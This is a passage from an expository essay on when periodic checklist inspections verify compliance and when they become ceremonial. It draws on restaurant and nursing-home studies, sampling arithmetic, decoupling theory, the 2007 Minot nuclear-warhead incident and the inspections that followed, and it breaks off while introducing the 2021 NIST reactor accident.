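# When periodic checklist inspections verify compliance and when they become ceremonial

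## What a checklist inspection is and what a clean report can show

A periodic checklist inspection is a repeated visit in which an outside inspector compares an operator's work with a fixed list of requirements and records the answers. The operator is the organisation under inspection and the staff who should be following its procedures. Restaurants, nursing homes, factories, oil tankers, nuclear reactors and the military units that look after nuclear weapons all receive such visits. Lawmakers and researchers have begun to ask for something similar at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

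Inspection results can have serious consequences. In the United States, health inspections determine whether a nursing home may collect payments from the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and they form the core of the star rating that families consult when they choose a home (Chen and Dillender, 2025, *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*). An old complaint is that operators tidy up for the inspector and relax afterwards, so the visit produces little but paperwork. This is true of some inspections but not others.

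### One inspection, step by step

Food hygiene inspection is a useful example because economists and lawyers have studied it closely. It starts from a standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a Model Food Code to help states and counties write their own rules, and the 2001 edition runs to nearly 600 pages, according to Ho, Sherman and Wyman in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* That is too much to work through in a restaurant kitchen, so the agency condenses the standard into a checklist. The model form that the FDA adopted in 2004 lists 27 "critical" violations. The checklist largely determines the inspection's scope, meaning the activities, records and places that the inspector may or must examine.

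Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, describe how local health departments schedule inspections by computing a due date for each establishment from its last visit and the riskiness of its operations. A shop that sells only prepackaged food gets fewer visits than a kitchen that handles raw ingredients. Complaints and suspected food poisoning trigger extra visits. Other regimes send inspectors first to the suspected worst performers, to whoever has waited longest, or to names drawn at random. The schedule also largely determines the operator's notice, which is advance knowledge, given or inferred, of when the inspector will come or what the inspector will ask. A manager who receives an unannounced visit every June can anticipate the next one. Predictable questions can give as much notice as a predictable date, which is why the tanker industry replaced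 its fixed questionnaire with a less predictable one.

The inspector samples some of the records and rooms, a few members of staff, and an hour or two of work. Each item on the list needs evidence, and some kinds of evidence are stronger than others. A document, such as a temperature log, shows that somebody wrote down a number. An interview shows that a cook can state the rule. Direct observation means watching the work, for instance to see whether the cook washes his hands after touching raw chicken. A test is the inspector's own measurement, such as a thermometer reading in the freezer. An inspector who reads only the log will pass a kitchen with a complete log and a warm freezer.

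Where the evidence falls short, the inspector records a deficiency (other regimes call it a finding, a citation, a violation or a negative observation) and usually grades it by seriousness. The operator answers with a corrective action, such as a repair or a training session. The inspector may return for a follow-up visit, which in food safety covers only the violations found before. The process is backed by a sanction, such as a fine, a poor grade in the window, the loss of public funding or closure. It can fail in its later steps as well as its earlier ones. If the inspector accepts a promise of retraining and never goes back to watch the work, the deficiency disappears from the file but may continue in practice.

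### Inspection, audit, certification and model evaluation

The words "audit" and "inspection" overlap in ordinary speech, and they overlap badly in AI policy. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit of an algorithm as an empirical study that compares a system's performance with expected behaviour, as part of a wider process of accountability. This definition is broad enough to let an auditor follow a lead or question the expectations themselves. The paper describes a regulatory inspection as a test, carried out by an independent state body, of whether a system complies with a specification, a standard or a regulation. A checklist inspection is a narrow kind of inspection with questions settled in advance, though private bodies use it as well as states.

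In certification, a body uses such work to decide whether to attest that an operator or a product meets a standard, often for a set period. People who read the certificate usually see none of the deficiencies behind it. In a model evaluation, the evaluator gives an AI model tasks and scores what it produces. This can show that the model helps with dangerous requests, but not whether the company's staff guarded the model against theft last month or ran the tests that the company's own policy requires before a release. Checking the operator's conduct takes records, interviews and observation.

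Who does the checking also matters. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish first-party audits by the developer, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by organisations that have no contract with the developer. Contractors keep some independence, but they may cater to the client's interests. This problem becomes acute when the inspected organisation chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays.

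### What a fixed list is good for

With a fixed list, inspectors ask every operator the same questions each year, so a regulator can compare the answers. A list is also cheap, and it lets people with modest training do work that would otherwise need an expert, because a closed question ("Is the freezer at or below the required temperature?") takes less judgement to answer than an open one ("Does this kitchen store food safely?"). When a US food-safety body discussed the form with 27 critical items, its members noted that a checklist would help consumers understand the results. Industry members worried that inspectors would write poorer comments, and comments help a kitchen improve.

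The evidence is mixed on whether a checklist helps inspectors notice more, as enthusiasts claim. Ho and colleagues studied a natural experiment in Seattle and the surrounding King County, where the health department revised its code in 2005. The department moved critical violations onto a checklist and left inspectors to recall noncritical ones from memory. Using 95,087 inspections from 2001 to 2009, the researchers compared how the same inspectors treated the same establishments before and after the revision, looking at 15 violations whose substance had not changed. The checklist had no detectable effect on what the inspectors cited, and the sample was large enough to rule out even moderately sized effects. Raising a violation from noncritical to critical did have a marked effect, so inspectors seem to have responded to what the department called important and hardly at all to the printed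 reminder.

In Florida, by contrast, the state gave restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 potential violations, and Jin and Lee report in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance* that its adoption led to 11% more detected violations. The two results may be compatible, since a reminder helps more when there are a thousand items to forget than when there are a few dozen. Still, the Seattle design isolates the effect of the list format unusually well, and it suggests that the safer argument for a checklist is that it makes inspectors' questions uniform, rather than that it helps them detect more violations.

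Uniform questions also have drawbacks. Items can stay on the list even if they have little to do with harm. Ho and colleagues cite a veteran food-safety auditor who put the share of irrelevant items at about 70%, though this is one person's estimate. Inspectors spend time on irrelevant items that they could have spent watching the work, and operators can learn a list that never changes.

### How much a sample can find

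Suppose an operator holds 500 records, say one for each time staff carried out a required safety check, and 10 of them are deficient. The inspector draws 30 at random. The probability that all 30 are sound is the number of ways to choose 30 from the 490 good records, divided by the number of ways to choose 30 from all 500:

P(at least one deficient record) = 1 − C(490, 30) / C(500, 30) ≈ 0.46

So the inspector misses the problem more often than not. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten deficient records, the inspector must read about 130 records, more than a quarter of the file. The chances for other numbers of deficient records are as follows.

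| Deficient records out of 500 | Chance that a random 30 include at least one | Chance that a random 130 include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 26% |
| 5 | 27% | 78% |
| 10 | 46% | 95% |
| 50 | 96% | over 99.9% |

A small sample is therefore likely to expose habitual failure but can easily miss rare failure. Thirty clean records allow the inspector to rule out, with 95% confidence, only deficiency rates above roughly 9%. That may be tolerable for hand-washing, but it offers little reassurance where a single lapse can cause a disaster. The size of the whole file makes almost no difference. If 100 of 5,000 records are deficient, a sample of 30 still has about a 45% chance of including at least one of them.

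These figures overstate how well an inspection detects deficiencies because they rest on two assumptions. The first is that the records are drawn at random. If the operator's staff choose which 30 records to bring out, the calculation no longer applies. The second is that a deficient record looks deficient. If staff signed for a check they never made, the record looks perfect, and no sample size will reveal the problem. Only direct observation, a test or some independent trace of the work could expose it.

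### What a clean report should do to an observer's belief

An inspection can miss things because it checks only a sample. How much an outsider should learn from a pass depends on both how often compliant operators pass and how often non-compliant ones do.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 operators comply with the rules. Compliant operators pass 95% of the time, occasionally failing because of bad luck or a trivial item. Non-compliant operators have notice and can prepare, so 80% of them pass. Clean reports then go to 57 compliant and 32 non-compliant operators. A clean report therefore raises the probability that an operator complies only slightly, from 60% to 64%.

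If inspectors give no notice and only 30% of the non-compliant operators pass, the clean reports go to 57 compliant and 12 non-compliant operators, and the share of passing operators that comply rises to 83%. The compliant operators pass at the same rate in both cases, so a clean report is more informative only because more non-compliant operators fail. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, the pass rate of compliant operators divided by that of non-compliant operators. The ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, with notice and 95/30, or about 3.2, without.

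When operators have notice, a failed inspection is more informative than a clean one. Only 11 of the 100 operators fail, but 8 of those 11 are non-compliant, so a failure lowers the estimated probability of compliance from 60% to 27%. An operator that cannot pass even after preparing probably has serious problems. A regulator can therefore truthfully cite serious findings from announced inspections even though clean reports from the same programme provide almost no evidence of compliance.

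Two clean reports in a row would raise belief in compliance to 68% with notice and 94% without, provided that the second visit were independent of the first. If the same preparation works each time, the second report adds almost no evidence, and ten clean annual reports may amount to a single piece of evidence.

An inspection is ceremonial when compliant and non-compliant operators pass it about equally often and it changes little in daily work. Both conditions must hold because an inspection can be useful either by showing which operators comply or by changing what they do. For example, fear of a visit may keep staff careful all year even if readers learn little from the report.

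Health inspection results almost certainly make American nursing homes look better than they are on an ordinary day. Chen and Dillender compared daily staffing and patient records around the dates of these inspections, which are officially unannounced. On the day of peak response, nurses at the average home worked a total of 10.2 more hours than usual, and nurse assistants worked 6.6 more. Admissions fell by 9%. Temporary discharges rose by 4%, mostly because homes sent patients to hospital and took them back soon afterwards, which left more staff for each remaining patient. Nearly all of these changes disappeared once the inspection ended, and staff hours were back at their usual level, or slightly below it, the next day.

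Yet the ratings still carried information. Chen and Dillender tested whether better-rated homes kept patients alive longer or merely attracted healthier ones. Patients tend to go to a home near where they live, so the study compared those who happened to live closer to a highly rated home with those who happened to live closer to a poorly rated one, in a sample of 5.6 million cases. A stay in a highly rated home was associated with a 90-day mortality rate 0.8 percentage points lower, about 5% of the average rate. The link was stronger among homes that increased their staffing less for the inspector, as one would expect if preparation makes ratings less informative. Even when every home prepares, the better homes may still do better at inspection. But the ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation in the homes' effects on mortality, so families and regulators should not rely on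 them too heavily.

Chen and Dillender could match 14 kinds of citation with measures of care. Some led to lasting improvements, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had limited effects. The study is a working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, though its main pattern agrees with separate work by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi. They find that nursing homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patient survival falls and rises in the same pattern. They estimate that unpredictable timing could increase effort as much as 12% more inspections would, with little loss of information. If so, an agency short of inspectors could benefit from a less regular schedule.

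### What a count of deficiencies measures

Reports are seldom simply clean or not. Most contain a number of deficiencies, and regulators like to plot that number over time or rank operators by it. The number mixes three quantities:

recorded deficiencies ≈ true failures × chance of noticing each × chance of recording what was noticed

If a kitchen has 20 real failures and its inspector notices 60% of them and records 80% of what he notices, his report will list about 10. A kitchen with 12 failures will also get a report listing about 10 if its inspector notices 90% of them and records 90% of those. The second kitchen is much safer, but readers can't tell that from the reports.

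Ibanez and Toffel isolated part of this effect by looking at inspectors' schedules. They used food inspection records with start and finish times from Lake County in Illinois, Camden County in New Jersey and the state of Alaska, covering 12,017 inspections of 3,399 establishments by 86 inspectors. Inspectors had limited control over the order of their visits, which depended largely on due dates and geography. An inspection's place in the inspector's working day should therefore have been unrelated to the kitchen's hygiene.

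Each successive inspection in a day produced 3.15% fewer cited violations than the one before. If that compounds, the fourth kitchen of the day is cited for about 9% fewer violations than it would have been as the first. A supplementary analysis indicated that this was not simply because inspectors left cleaner establishments for later in the day. Citations also fell by 5.07% when an inspection was likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time, judging by the length of the previous visit to that establishment. Each additional violation at one establishment raised the count at the inspector's next, unrelated one by 1.51%. A worsening trend at one establishment also made the inspector stricter at the next, but an improving trend did not make the inspector correspondingly more lenient.

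Ibanez and Toffel attribute the first result to fatigue, the second to a wish to get home, and the rest to mood and to fresh impressions of how well businesses in general behave. The data include citations but not inspectors' states of mind, so these explanations are less certain than the effects. The analysis also assumes that inspectors may miss violations but do not invent them, because they need evidence for a citation. The inspectors the researchers interviewed agreed. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the strictness carried over from earlier visits were doubled and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared. None of these effects is large, but they are telling because they arise among trained officials who have no stake in the result.

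Other studies of restaurants find larger distortions. Jin and Lee find that a new inspector reports 13 to 18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, probably because people pay closer attention the first time. Inspectors' willingness to record what they notice can change the count much more. The economist Makofske found that inspectors under-reported certain violations, in some cases by 31 to 90%, when those violations were likely to affect a restaurant's letter grade. The grade was meant to inform the public, but its importance made some inspectors reluctant to record violations that would lower it.

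A falling count, then, may mean better kitchens or tired, familiar or lenient inspectors. The best way to tell is to compare the count with an outcome measure (a measure of the harm the rules exist to prevent, such as illness, injuries or emissions). The next best is to compare it with an independent test of the conditions that cause the harm. Inspection results sometimes agree with such tests. An abstract reproduced in barfblog's *Make it mandatory* reports that food hygiene scores in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, given by trained inspectors following a consistent procedure, are associated with microbiological contamination of food samples from the same premises.

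### Why inspections might turn into ceremony

Sociologists have suggested a deeper reason for empty inspections than the tiredness or leniency of individuals: both sides may prefer them. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and written policies) from its day-to-day work. It argues that many organisations adopt formal structures because the law, public opinion and the professions expect them to, whereas the standard theory held that they do so to coordinate work efficiently. When safety or pollution becomes a public concern, organisations set up a programme for it. The programme brings them legitimacy and resources, whether or not it makes anything safer.

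General rules often fit particular jobs badly, and an organisation that enforced all its formal rules would disrupt its work and create a public record of its own inconsistency. Organisations therefore resort to decoupling, the separation of formal procedures and records from what the staff do. Outsiders get files that satisfy them, while the staff do the job as they see fit. The arrangement depends on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everybody assumes that everybody else is doing their part.

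Inspection threatens this because it may turn up deviations, and because inspecting at all implies that good faith is not enough. Meyer and Rowan therefore predict that such organisations will keep inspection to a minimum and turn what remains into ritual. They add that outsiders also avoid looking closely, including governments, which ordinarily do not evaluate the programmes they routinely fund.

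The theory also suggests that decoupling is more likely where outsiders cannot easily judge an organisation's output. A customer or an official can examine a car and see whether it works, so efficiency matters to a carmaker. A school's product is far harder to judge, so outsiders look instead at whether the school has the proper forms, and decoupling becomes useful to it. Meyer and Rowan did not think of this as fraud. Staff in a decoupled organisation may work hard and improvise well, and the result may be perfectly good. An operator can be safe without following its own manual, but a clean report on the manual is no reason to believe that it is safe.

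All this is theory, supported by examples rather than measurements. It explains why an inspection might become ceremonial but doesn't show how many do. The nursing homes fit the theory only partly, because they prepared for the inspector much as it would predict, but the ratings still retained some value.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, raised the same suspicion about auditing as a whole. In *The audit society*, first published in 1997, Power (1999) argued that auditing had changed as it spread from company accounts into hospitals, schools and much of public life. Auditors could not easily judge the quality of surgery or teaching, but they could check whether an organisation had a system for controlling quality and kept records of using it. Organisations responded by making themselves auditable. On Power's account, this can go wrong in two ways. The paperwork may lose its connection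 to the work, which is decoupling again, or the audit may colonise the work, as staff come to put their effort into whatever leaves a record. The second failure lies outside the definition of a ceremonial inspection, because conduct does change, though for the worse.

*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three of the objections to Power's thesis: that he had generalised from the United Kingdom, that he had sampled on the dependent variable, and that he had offered no mechanism by which the audit society sustains itself. The second objection, that he chose cases because they showed the result he wanted to explain, is the most serious. Someone who studied only kitchens that had poisoned their customers, and found that each had a recent clean report, could not tell from this how many clean reports go to clean kitchens. The same caution applies to any inspection that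 became famous because an accident followed it.

Power answers the third objection with a model of the audit trail, set out in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019). In the model, the trail is a process that produces accounts an auditor can check, and it also disposes the people who produce them to go on producing more. That would explain why auditing keeps growing although so many academics and practitioners complain about it. Power concluded from the model that accounting and auditing are "not inherently value-subverting and may be value-enhancing", a milder verdict than the one usually associated with his book. A nurse who signs for each dose of a drug leaves a trail for an auditor and also tells the nurse on the next shift what the patient has had. Whether the signature helps the patient or only fills a box depends on whether she gave the dose and whether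 anyone ever checks.

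## Inspections of US nuclear weapons units before and after the 2007 Minot incident

US Air Force staff used to check the serial number of a bomber's nuclear weapon and sign a formal document each time the weapon passed from one crew to the next. Bomber bases had dropped the practice by August 2007, when airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear warheads onto a B-52 that then flew to Louisiana. Inspectors had examined weapons handling at such bases without questioning the change. After the incident, the Air Force inspected its nuclear units so intensively that Pentagon advisers urged it to cut back.

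### What a nuclear surety inspection checks

"Surety" is the military term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and reliable. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) gives a detailed public account of how the armed forces inspect for it. The board independently advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force on nuclear weapons surety, led by retired general Larry Welch, a former Air Force Chief of Staff, published four reports between 2008 and 2013 that deal with these inspections.

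Under the system the task force described, the Air Force carried out a nuclear surety inspection of each unit every 18 months. Inspecting a bomber or missile wing, the unit that operates a base's aircraft or missiles, typically took 65 to 80 inspectors six to eight days. The inspection manual lists ten areas: management, technical work on the weapons, tools and handling equipment, the condition of the stockpile, storage and maintenance buildings, security, safety, supply, the movement of weapons, and the Personnel Reliability Program. Under that program, commanders screen everyone with access to nuclear weapons for medical or other reasons to doubt their fitness.

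A nuclear surety inspection (NSI) has only two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Satisfactory is therefore the best result a wing can get, and it keeps the wing certified for its nuclear mission, according to *5BW completes NSI with satisfactory rating*, which Arellano (2009) wrote for Minot's public affairs office.

About every five years, a team from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), part of the Defense Department, inspected the same activities alongside the Air Force team. The DTRA team wrote its own report, but only the Air Force team's report determined the grade. A separate readiness inspection tested whether a bomber wing could prepare its weapons and aircraft for a nuclear mission within set time limits.

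### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana after removing their warheads. One B-52 carried twelve missiles, six on a pylon under each wing, but the six on one pylon still contained nuclear warheads. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by Welch's task force, traced the mistake to a change of plan. Minot staff had replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose missiles held components closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the internal work documents that crews used each day, so the crews loaded the original pylon, which nobody had prepared for the flight.

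A missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without. The procedure therefore required four groups of staff to verify the payloads in turn:

1. The breakout crew, which opened the storage building, had to verify the payload and safety status of every missile inside before any other work began.
2. The convoy crew had to verify the payload before connecting the trailer to the tow vehicle.
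3. The aircraft's crew chief had to verify the payloads before accepting the load.
4. The aircrew had to check every missile on both pylons before accepting them.

The breakout crew did not check properly, and the other three groups did not follow the procedure for their own checks. The mistake went unnoticed over 29 and 30 August until a convoy crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), said that nobody had noticed the warheads were missing for more than 36 hours. Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell testified there that the weapons had never been in an unsafe condition and had stayed in the hands of airmen throughout.

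The shortcuts had built up over years. The first verification should take about 45 minutes, but crews had begun hitching up the trailer before it was finished. Staff had once marked inert missiles with placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it, but at Minot the marking had been reduced to a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. Missile bases still required signatures when warheads changed hands, but bomber bases did not, supposedly because bomber weapons moved only within the base. The breakout crew's and aircrew's checklists told them to "verify which payload is installed", but some of the airmen the task force interviewed did not take this to mean a physical check.

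Some of this was decoupling, since staff departed from checks that were still in force. But the rules themselves had also weakened. The task force found no written directive on how to mark an inert missile, so an inspector checking the sheet of paper against the rules would have had little to cite.

### What the inspectors missed

Minot's bomber unit, the 5th Bomb Wing, had its last surety inspection before the incident in June 2006, according to Air Combat Command's *Defense Nuclear Surety Inspection conducted at Minot* (2008). It presumably passed, because it still held its nuclear certification in August 2007, but the Defense Science Board task force's report on inspections includes no table of earlier grades. Surety inspectors regularly examined how units removed weapons from storage, transported them to the aircraft and loaded them, and how aircrews accepted them, including the verification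 at each stage. All four stages went wrong at Minot, yet the task force found no mention of the shortcuts in the inspection reports.

Advance notice may be part of the explanation. Units knew when inspectors were coming, and a crew being watched is likely to take the full 45 minutes.

Inspections that a unit passed before an accident look bad in hindsight, so the grades given afterward are fairer evidence of how well inspections worked. The Air Force ordered limited surety inspections of all its nuclear-capable units, not just the two involved in the incident. Between September 2007 and April 2008, when the task force expected inspectors to be most alert, they completed 21 surety inspections and graded 20 satisfactory. The DTRA inspectors who took part judged five of the units unsatisfactory.

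If the DTRA inspectors were right, the official teams passed at least four of the five deficient units. Even if those teams passed every compliant unit, compliant units were at most 1.25 times as likely to pass as deficient ones. This is close to the ratio of 1.2 in the invented example of operators with time to prepare. The sample is small, and the DTRA teams may have been too harsh, but the task force had also found confusion and questionable practices in bomber units weeks after the incident.

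Welch also told senators that the scope of readiness inspections had become more and more limited, "to the point where they don't really demonstrate operational readiness", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reported. Until 1992, inspectors tested bomber units every 18 months by having them prepare their whole force against the clock, refuel in the air and fly a simulated attack. That year the Air Force disbanded Strategic Air Command, which had run its nuclear bombers and missiles. It then held no readiness inspections of bomber units until 1996, when it resumed them, but only every 36 months. Some of the later inspections required a wing to prepare as few as one aircraft.

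Meanwhile, Air Combat Command, which by then ran the bombers, had added loading and alert exercises to their surety inspections to fill the three-year gap, but left out the time limits that made such exercises realistic. The task force thought the added exercises reduced the attention inspectors gave to administration and technical work. Narrow scope therefore explains the weak readiness inspections better than it explains Minot, where surety inspectors were looking at the right activities and still missed the problem.

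The task force blamed that more on unclear rules and unprepared inspectors. In the early 1990s the Air Force had replaced its regulations with looser "instructions", which described what to do but not how to do it. Inspectors and supervisors then argued over what the instructions meant. The Air Force set no formal qualifications for joining an inspection team and offered no training course of its own.

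The Navy inspected its missile submarine crews differently. Each inspection took 12 to 15 inspectors three or four days, and they had to support every finding with a specific reference to a Navy instruction or manual. Sailors of all ranks told the task force that these inspections were effective. Their approval is weak evidence that inspectors catch failures, but requiring a written basis for each finding at least exposes requirements that nobody has written down.

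### The tenets of an effective inspection programme

The Defense Science Board's task force set out what it called the basic tenets of effective inspection. In plain terms, they are:

1. The purpose of inspection is to assure the mission, by assessing whether a unit is ready to carry it out safely, securely and reliably.
2. The foundation is the unit commander's own programme of inspections and exercises, for which no outside inspection can substitute.
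3. The unit commander is fully accountable for the unit's readiness and should understand it better than anyone, drawing on that programme and on assistance visits from headquarters experts.
4. Control of outside inspection belongs to the higher commander who is directly responsible for delivering the military capability.
5. If senior commanders rely on inspectors as their main source of knowledge about a unit, the system is not working.
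6. Inspectors verify readiness, and do not educate or mentor the people they inspect.

Under these tenets, the commander assesses the unit, and outside inspectors confirm or reject that assessment. At Minot, inspectors would have had to ask whether the wing's leaders knew that crews were hitching trailers during verification, as well as whether a crew could perform the verification correctly.

The task force excluded mentoring from inspections because it confuses both sides about why the inspector is there and can produce "inappropriate empathy". An inspector who teaches a crew in the morning may find it hard to fail them in the afternoon. The restaurant industry took the opposite view, worrying that a checklist would reduce the comments that help a kitchen improve. The task force separated the two jobs, using assistance visits to help units and inspections to judge them.

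The fourth tenet is harder to reconcile with the task force's own evidence. The teams that passed 20 units out of 21 worked for the commands responsible for those units, whereas the harsher DTRA inspectors came from outside. The task force considered DTRA teams more objective, but it also argued that units take findings seriously when their own commander's authority backs them. It therefore proposed that DTRA stop inspecting units in parallel and instead observe the Air Force inspectors during every surety inspection and report on their performance to senior officials. DTRA could still carry out special inspections of its own. The proposal would preserve an outside view, but observers who judge an inspection team may learn less about the unit than they would by inspecting it.

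### Stricter inspections and failed units

After the incident, the Air Force withdrew the 5th Bomb Wing's nuclear certification, removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. The wing passed a surety inspection in March 2008 after months of intense preparation and regained its certification, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

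Minot failed an inspection in May 2008. More than 140 inspectors from several agencies spent nearly ten days there and found problems with security and the movement of weapons. *Under the Microscope*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that inspectors returned for a re-test in August.

Stricter grading is at least as likely an explanation as a decline at the wing between March and May. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Meltdown* quoted Air Combat Command's inspector general as saying that "anything less than full compliance is unacceptable", and reported the command's statement that even wrong tyre pressure on a transport vehicle could fail a unit. The Washington Times (2009) reported further failures in 2008, naming the 341st Missile Wing at Malmstrom in Montana, and officials confirmed to the paper that stricter inspections had uncovered additional problems.

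This strictness had drawbacks as well as benefits. When inspectors may fail a sound unit over a tyre, their results reveal little about which units are safe, just as when they pass nearly everyone. Because there were only two grades, the public could not tell from the result whether a lapse in security was serious or trivial.

The Air Force also gave units less notice of inspections. Darnell had told senators in February 2008 that it was considering this, and in May 2009 Minot had its first no-notice surety inspection. Arellano reported that the inspection lasted ten days and covered 14 major graded areas, and that the wing received a satisfactory grade. That pass is better evidence of compliance than the one in March 2008, because the wing had less opportunity to prepare.

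### How inspection became a burden

By the time Welch's task force returned in 2010, nuclear units faced at least ten kinds of inspection and evaluation. In the Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011), the task force counted the days on which Minot's two wings had to make a special effort for inspections, exercises or visitors.

| Period | Days of high effort (such as a major inspection) | Days of significant effort (such as a major exercise) | Days of medium effort | Days free of special effort, including weekends and holidays |
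|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 190 | 98 | 72 | 69 |
| 2009 | 204 | 192 | 73 | 65 |
| January to August 2010 | 168 | 114 | 75 | 25 |

The categories overlap because several activities often fell on the same day. In both 2008 and 2009, the base had fewer free days (last column) than the year's roughly 104 weekend days. In the first eight months of 2010, only about one day in ten was free.

The inspection teams had grown as well. In Europe, 80 to 90 inspectors might examine a weapons support squadron of fewer than 150 people. Eight or ten inspectors commonly watched two technicians do one job. At one squadron, nine inspectors went through the reliability records of 142 people, which a single staff member managed.

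The task force mainly argued that when inspections came too close together, units had no time to make the corrections that were supposed to make weapons safer. The same people prepared for an inspection, went through it and corrected the deficiencies afterwards. Inspections and exercises also interrupted B-52 maintenance at a time when the bomber wings were short of experienced crew chiefs. Nearly 48% of the senior sergeants in nuclear weapons maintenance worked at higher headquarters, where they wrote policies or inspected the rest.

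Crowds of inspectors and the demands they made also changed the job, so an inspection may have revealed little about how the same technicians worked on an ordinary day. Clearing a party of observers into an aircraft shelter in Europe could take an hour and a half. Technicians worked on battered training weapons, and inspectors typically made them identify and record every old scratch, which could add more than an hour to a 30-minute job. If inspectors were chatting and missed a step, they would not accept that the technician had done it, and at least one unit failed its inspection as a result.

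The task force had recommended in 2008 that helping units be kept separate from judging them, but the visits meant to help them turned into inspections. Headquarters sent "assistance" teams six months before each surety inspection, and these teams looked for faults that commanders then had to answer in writing. Several commanders thought the visits mainly protected headquarters from the embarrassment of a failed unit.

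Some senior officers defended the pressure because they believed they had to "inspect in" quality until the old culture of care returned. The task force replied that this culture had largely returned in the operating units, and judged the risk of another unauthorised transfer to be near zero. It said the surge of oversight had helped achieve this, but objected to making an emergency measure permanent. It recommended one surety inspection and one readiness inspection every 18 months, with re-inspections only after an unsatisfactory grade or a significant negative trend. Commanders would close out lesser deficiencies themselves.

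We don't know exactly how much the surge achieved. In *Defense Science Board*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen pointed out that the task force did not describe in detail how proficiency had changed, and said it would have been interesting to see the effect on units' grades. The task force relied mainly on visits and interviews, which are good evidence of workload and morale but weaker evidence of safety. The Air Force also changed its leadership, rules and organisation after 2007, so nobody can credit the improvement to inspections alone.

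Two years later, in the Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013), the task force reported some relief from inspections, with fewer outside inspections, a scheduler who limited visits to the wings, and a shift towards self-inspection. But units spent some of the freed days on exercises that prepared them for larger exercises, which in turn prepared them for the inspectors. At one base, inspectors recorded a major finding because identification stickers on personnel files measured 1.5 inches instead of 2.

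### The cheating at Malmstrom

In 2014 the Air Force faced a scandal over missile officers at Malmstrom who had cheated on proficiency tests. The tests assessed individual officers rather than units, but the cheating shows what can happen when a test of competence is also used to judge careers.

An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) examined the case together with cheating at a Navy nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina. The reviewers concluded that in both places, tests meant to show whether people could do a job had come to determine their careers. People therefore strongly wanted the highest possible scores, and honesty seemed less important because the tests were only weakly related to the work. The reviewers added that these pressures did not justify cheating.

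They also described how such tests get harder without getting better. Sailors said that if too many people passed, outside organisations would conclude that the exam lacked rigour. Examiners therefore added obscure questions and made sailors memorise procedures that they should read from a checklist when operating a reactor. The reviewers found similar problems in the Air Force's nuclear units, where tests became harder when results looked too good.

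Inspections had created much the same incentives for commanders. One person's mistake and one inspector's judgement could fail an entire submarine or wing. The Defense Department had relaxed many of its record-keeping rules for the Personnel Reliability Program, but the reviewers found no commander who had ordered an end to the old practices. Most commanders acknowledged that they kept them to protect themselves against inspection findings, although they learned nothing useful from the extra work about whether their people were fit for duty. Power described this effect as the colonisation of work by audit.

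### Two routes to failure

The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that the Air Force inspected too little before 2007 and too much afterwards, and that the right amount lies somewhere in between. Before 2007, readiness inspections had become too rare and too limited to show whether a wing could do its job. Surety inspections, however, already brought dozens of inspectors to a base for a week. More of these visits, with the same notice, vague rules and inspectors, might well have produced more satisfactory grades without ending the shortcuts.

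The excessive inspections that followed the incident did find deficiencies, but they took up the time that staff needed to correct them and gave commanders reason to care more about the next grade than about the mission. Weak inspection had more serious consequences, because it left a dangerous practice undiscovered until six warheads went missing. The best-documented effects of excessive inspection were lost time, poor morale and distorted priorities, which an organisation may reasonably accept for a while after a serious accident.

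By June 2014 the Air Force had overhauled its general inspection system so that units could concentrate on daily performance. It had not applied the new approach to nuclear surety inspections, where the Department of Defense reviewers thought it would help most. A surety inspection of a wing could still involve 90 inspectors in the United States and 150 in Europe. DTRA teams were still inspecting units in parallel with the Air Force, now every 54 months, although Welch's task force had advised them six years earlier to inspect the inspectors instead. The 2014 reviewers again recommended ending the parallel inspections. They also wanted inspectors to report how well headquarters supported each unit and which headquarters demands made the unit's work harder.

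## Annual inspections of the NIST test reactor before its 2021 accident

Inspectors at Minot watched crews handle weapons and still missed the shortcuts, perhaps because the crews knew when the inspectors would come. At the NIST research reactor in Maryland, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, seldom watched the most important work. They read the records of it instead, and passed the reactor's fuel handling every year from 2016 to 2020. In February 2021, a fuel element partly melted because a refuelling crew had not locked it in place.

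### The accident and the latch check

The reactor belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and supplies neutrons for experiments by about 3,000 researchers a year. Its core holds 30 fuel elements. About eight times a year, two shifts of licensed staff spend about 12 hours replacing and rearranging them. The crew works from above with long tools, and until the accident it could not see whether an element had latched.

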